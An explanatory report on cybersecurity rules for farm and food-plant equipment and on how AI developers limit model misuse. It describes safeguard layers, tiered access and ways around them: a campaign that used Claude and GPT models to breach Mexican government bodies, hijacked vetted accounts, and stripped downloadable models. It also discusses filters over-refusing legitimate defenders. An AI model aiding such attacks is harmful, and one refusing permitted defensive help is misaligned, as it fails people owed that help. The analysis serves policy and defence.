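The reporting rule took effect a month before the October attack. A maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must also tell affected customers what they can do. The rule covers products sold years ago, so it is one of the few new duties that could help the owner of an old refrigeration controller.

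The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the rule worked in October. The Romanian shops' systems were still directly accessible from the internet when the second wave came, so any warnings that went out did not get every exposed controller disconnected. A maker may not know who owns its older products, particularly those sold through installers.

From December 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Using the same factory password for every unit would probably break this rule. If DomainTools Investigations is right that the refrigeration controllers still had their default passwords, the rule addresses the weakness that mattered most. But it mainly binds makers and sellers, so an installer could still undo much of the benefit by connecting a secure controller to the internet with a weak password.

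The Act also covers online services that a maker designs and that its product needs to work. This matters for tractors because the most serious published flaws in John Deere's systems and in the FJDynamics steering kit were in online services. The Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Farmers outside Europe may benefit too, since makers have little reason to build a less secure version for other countries.

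#### How long must support last?

Makers will have to fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The support period is supposed to reflect how long people are likely to use the product. Riashy, the farm machinery consultant, puts the working life of farm machines at 20 to 40 years, so a tractor supported for only five years might keep working for another 15 to 35 years after support ended. A regulator could reasonably object to that, but no one yet knows how strict regulators will be.

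Makers must also tell buyers when support will end. This may be one of the more useful rules for small farms, because a farmer can compare two milking robots by their support dates without knowing anything about software.

The Act generally expects products to install security updates automatically, but it makes an allowance for industrial equipment, where an update at the wrong moment could stop a production line. This allowance is sensible, but it means factories will still be slow to install updates, which leaves food plants vulnerable.

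The new design rules also exempt spare parts. If a controller fails, a plant can replace it with an identical one built to the old specification. Without this exemption, a plant might have to scrap a working production line because of one broken component. But the exemption will also keep some insecure designs in use well after 2027.

Makers can assess most products themselves, without an outside inspector, so the rules' effect will depend heavily on how often national authorities test products on sale. The main rules are not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how well they work. The case for them rests on incidents like the refrigeration attacks, in which better default settings might have prevented much of the damage.

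The Machinery Regulation, which has a narrower purpose, requires makers to protect a machine's safety-related controls against deliberate interference as well as accidents. Machines must also record changes to certain software and settings. These records could help investigators after an attack on a bottling line.

#### Standards for farm machinery

Laws like these leave most technical detail to standards, which engineers and manufacturers write together. A United Nations regulation, which the EU applies to new vehicles, already sets binding cybersecurity rules for cars. It doesn't cover tractors, so in Europe many of their cybersecurity requirements will come from the Cyber Resilience Act.

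The International Organization for Standardization is working on ISO 24882, a cybersecurity standard for farm and earth-moving machinery, to fill in some of the detail. A common standard could help tractors work safely with other companies' implements, which no single maker can ensure alone. It could also give dealers and farmers specific requirements to ask for in contracts.

But an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it usually changes new designs rather than machines already in use. Large manufacturers tend to have the most people to send to standards meetings. A small company that makes add-on steering kits may have more trouble meeting the standard, even though its products can control the same tractors.

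Without waiting for a law, equipment makers can fix their online services for every customer at once, and they can pay outsiders to find flaws, as John Deere does. They could also publish how many customers have installed an important update, which FJDynamics did not do for its steering kits.

### How AI developers limit misuse

AI developers use several layers of protection to keep hackers from misusing their models. They train a model to refuse harmful requests. Because a cleverly worded request can sometimes get around this training, they also run separate filters, usually smaller AI models, that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

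A single request often looks harmless, so developers also monitor accounts over time. A question about how a controller stores its settings could come from a student, but it looks suspicious if the same account has also asked for help with stolen passwords and for a list of a company's servers. The developer can then ban the account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts its researchers studied.

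Developers also publish threat reports on the misuse they find. These help other companies and governments recognise similar attacks, but a report published months after an attack does little to help the first victims.

These safeguards protect small farms as much as multinational dairies, even if the farmer has never heard of Anthropic, because a model that refuses to help an attacker does so whoever the target is. The protection ends when the attacker switches to a model without such safeguards.

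#### One model with two levels of access

Restricted access is meant to keep the most dangerous help from the public while leaving it available to defenders. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

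Mythos and Fable differ mainly in what Anthropic allows each customer to do. A security company could use Mythos to look for flaws in a controller and report them to the maker, while a member of the public who asked Fable for the same help might get a refusal.

Few food companies are likely to get this access directly. A large processor with its own security team might make a good case for it, but a farm or a cheese factory with one IT employee is not a cybersecurity organisation. They would have to benefit through the companies that make or protect their equipment. This can work well for software that updates itself, but badly for a controller whose maker no longer exists.

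Vetting also gives attackers a new target, because an intruder who took over an approved company's account might get help that the public version refuses. The developer can reduce this risk by monitoring approved accounts as well, but unusual hacking activity is harder to spot at a company whose job is to test security.

### Defenders get refusals too

Attackers and defenders often ask AI systems the same questions. A farmer who can't log in to a barn's ventilation controller on a hot day urgently needs to know how to regain control. An intruder might describe the same problem in the same words, and the AI company can't tell who owns the barn.

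When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block more legitimate questions than harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 10,000 questions about the security of industrial equipment, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' questions and 5% of the others would stop 90 harmful questions and 495 legitimate ones.

An attacker refused by the filter may try another model, while a farmer may give up or follow worse advice from a website. Large companies can hire an expert or apply for special access, so the filter may be most frustrating for the people who most need free help.

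Blocking fewer questions would not necessarily be better, though. One attacker who gets into a widely used controller could affect hundreds of businesses, as in France, while most refusals cause only inconvenience. A sensible filter would allow explanations of how to protect a controller and block working help to break into one. Developers already try to do this, but the same information often serves both purposes.

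### Do the safeguards work?

The public evidence on whether these safeguards work is mixed, and much of it comes from the AI companies. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused far more forbidden hacking requests than an earlier model did. This is good evidence of progress, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how many real attackers gave up or how many defenders the model refused to help.

An attacker used Claude and GPT models to break into several government organisations in Mexico, which shows that earlier safeguards could fail badly. Current models have stronger protection, so the same campaign might not succeed today. Still, the case shows that a company's policy against hacking is not enough evidence that its models won't help with it.

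Successful safeguards are also hard to observe. If a filter discourages someone from attacking a grain silo, there is no incident to report. Researchers could test safeguards better by giving people a realistic attack task on a simulated food plant and randomly assigning each person a model with or without safeguards. They could then measure how much the safeguards reduce the help attackers get from the model, and run a similar test with defenders to see how much help they lose.

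### Models that anyone can download

Developers cannot monitor or ban people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and those users can often remove its safeguards. The participants in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' trial used a downloadable model, so restrictions on Mythos or Astra would not have reduced the help they got.

Restricting the strongest models can still delay when beginners get a model that does the work without guidance, so people who conclude that restrictions are pointless go too far.

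How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose downloadable models take nine months to match a restricted one. A software company that installs fixes within two weeks can use almost all of that time. A food plant that stops for maintenance once a year has only a three-in-four chance of stopping within those nine months. For a controller that will never get another update, the delay helps only if the owner uses it to disconnect or replace the device.
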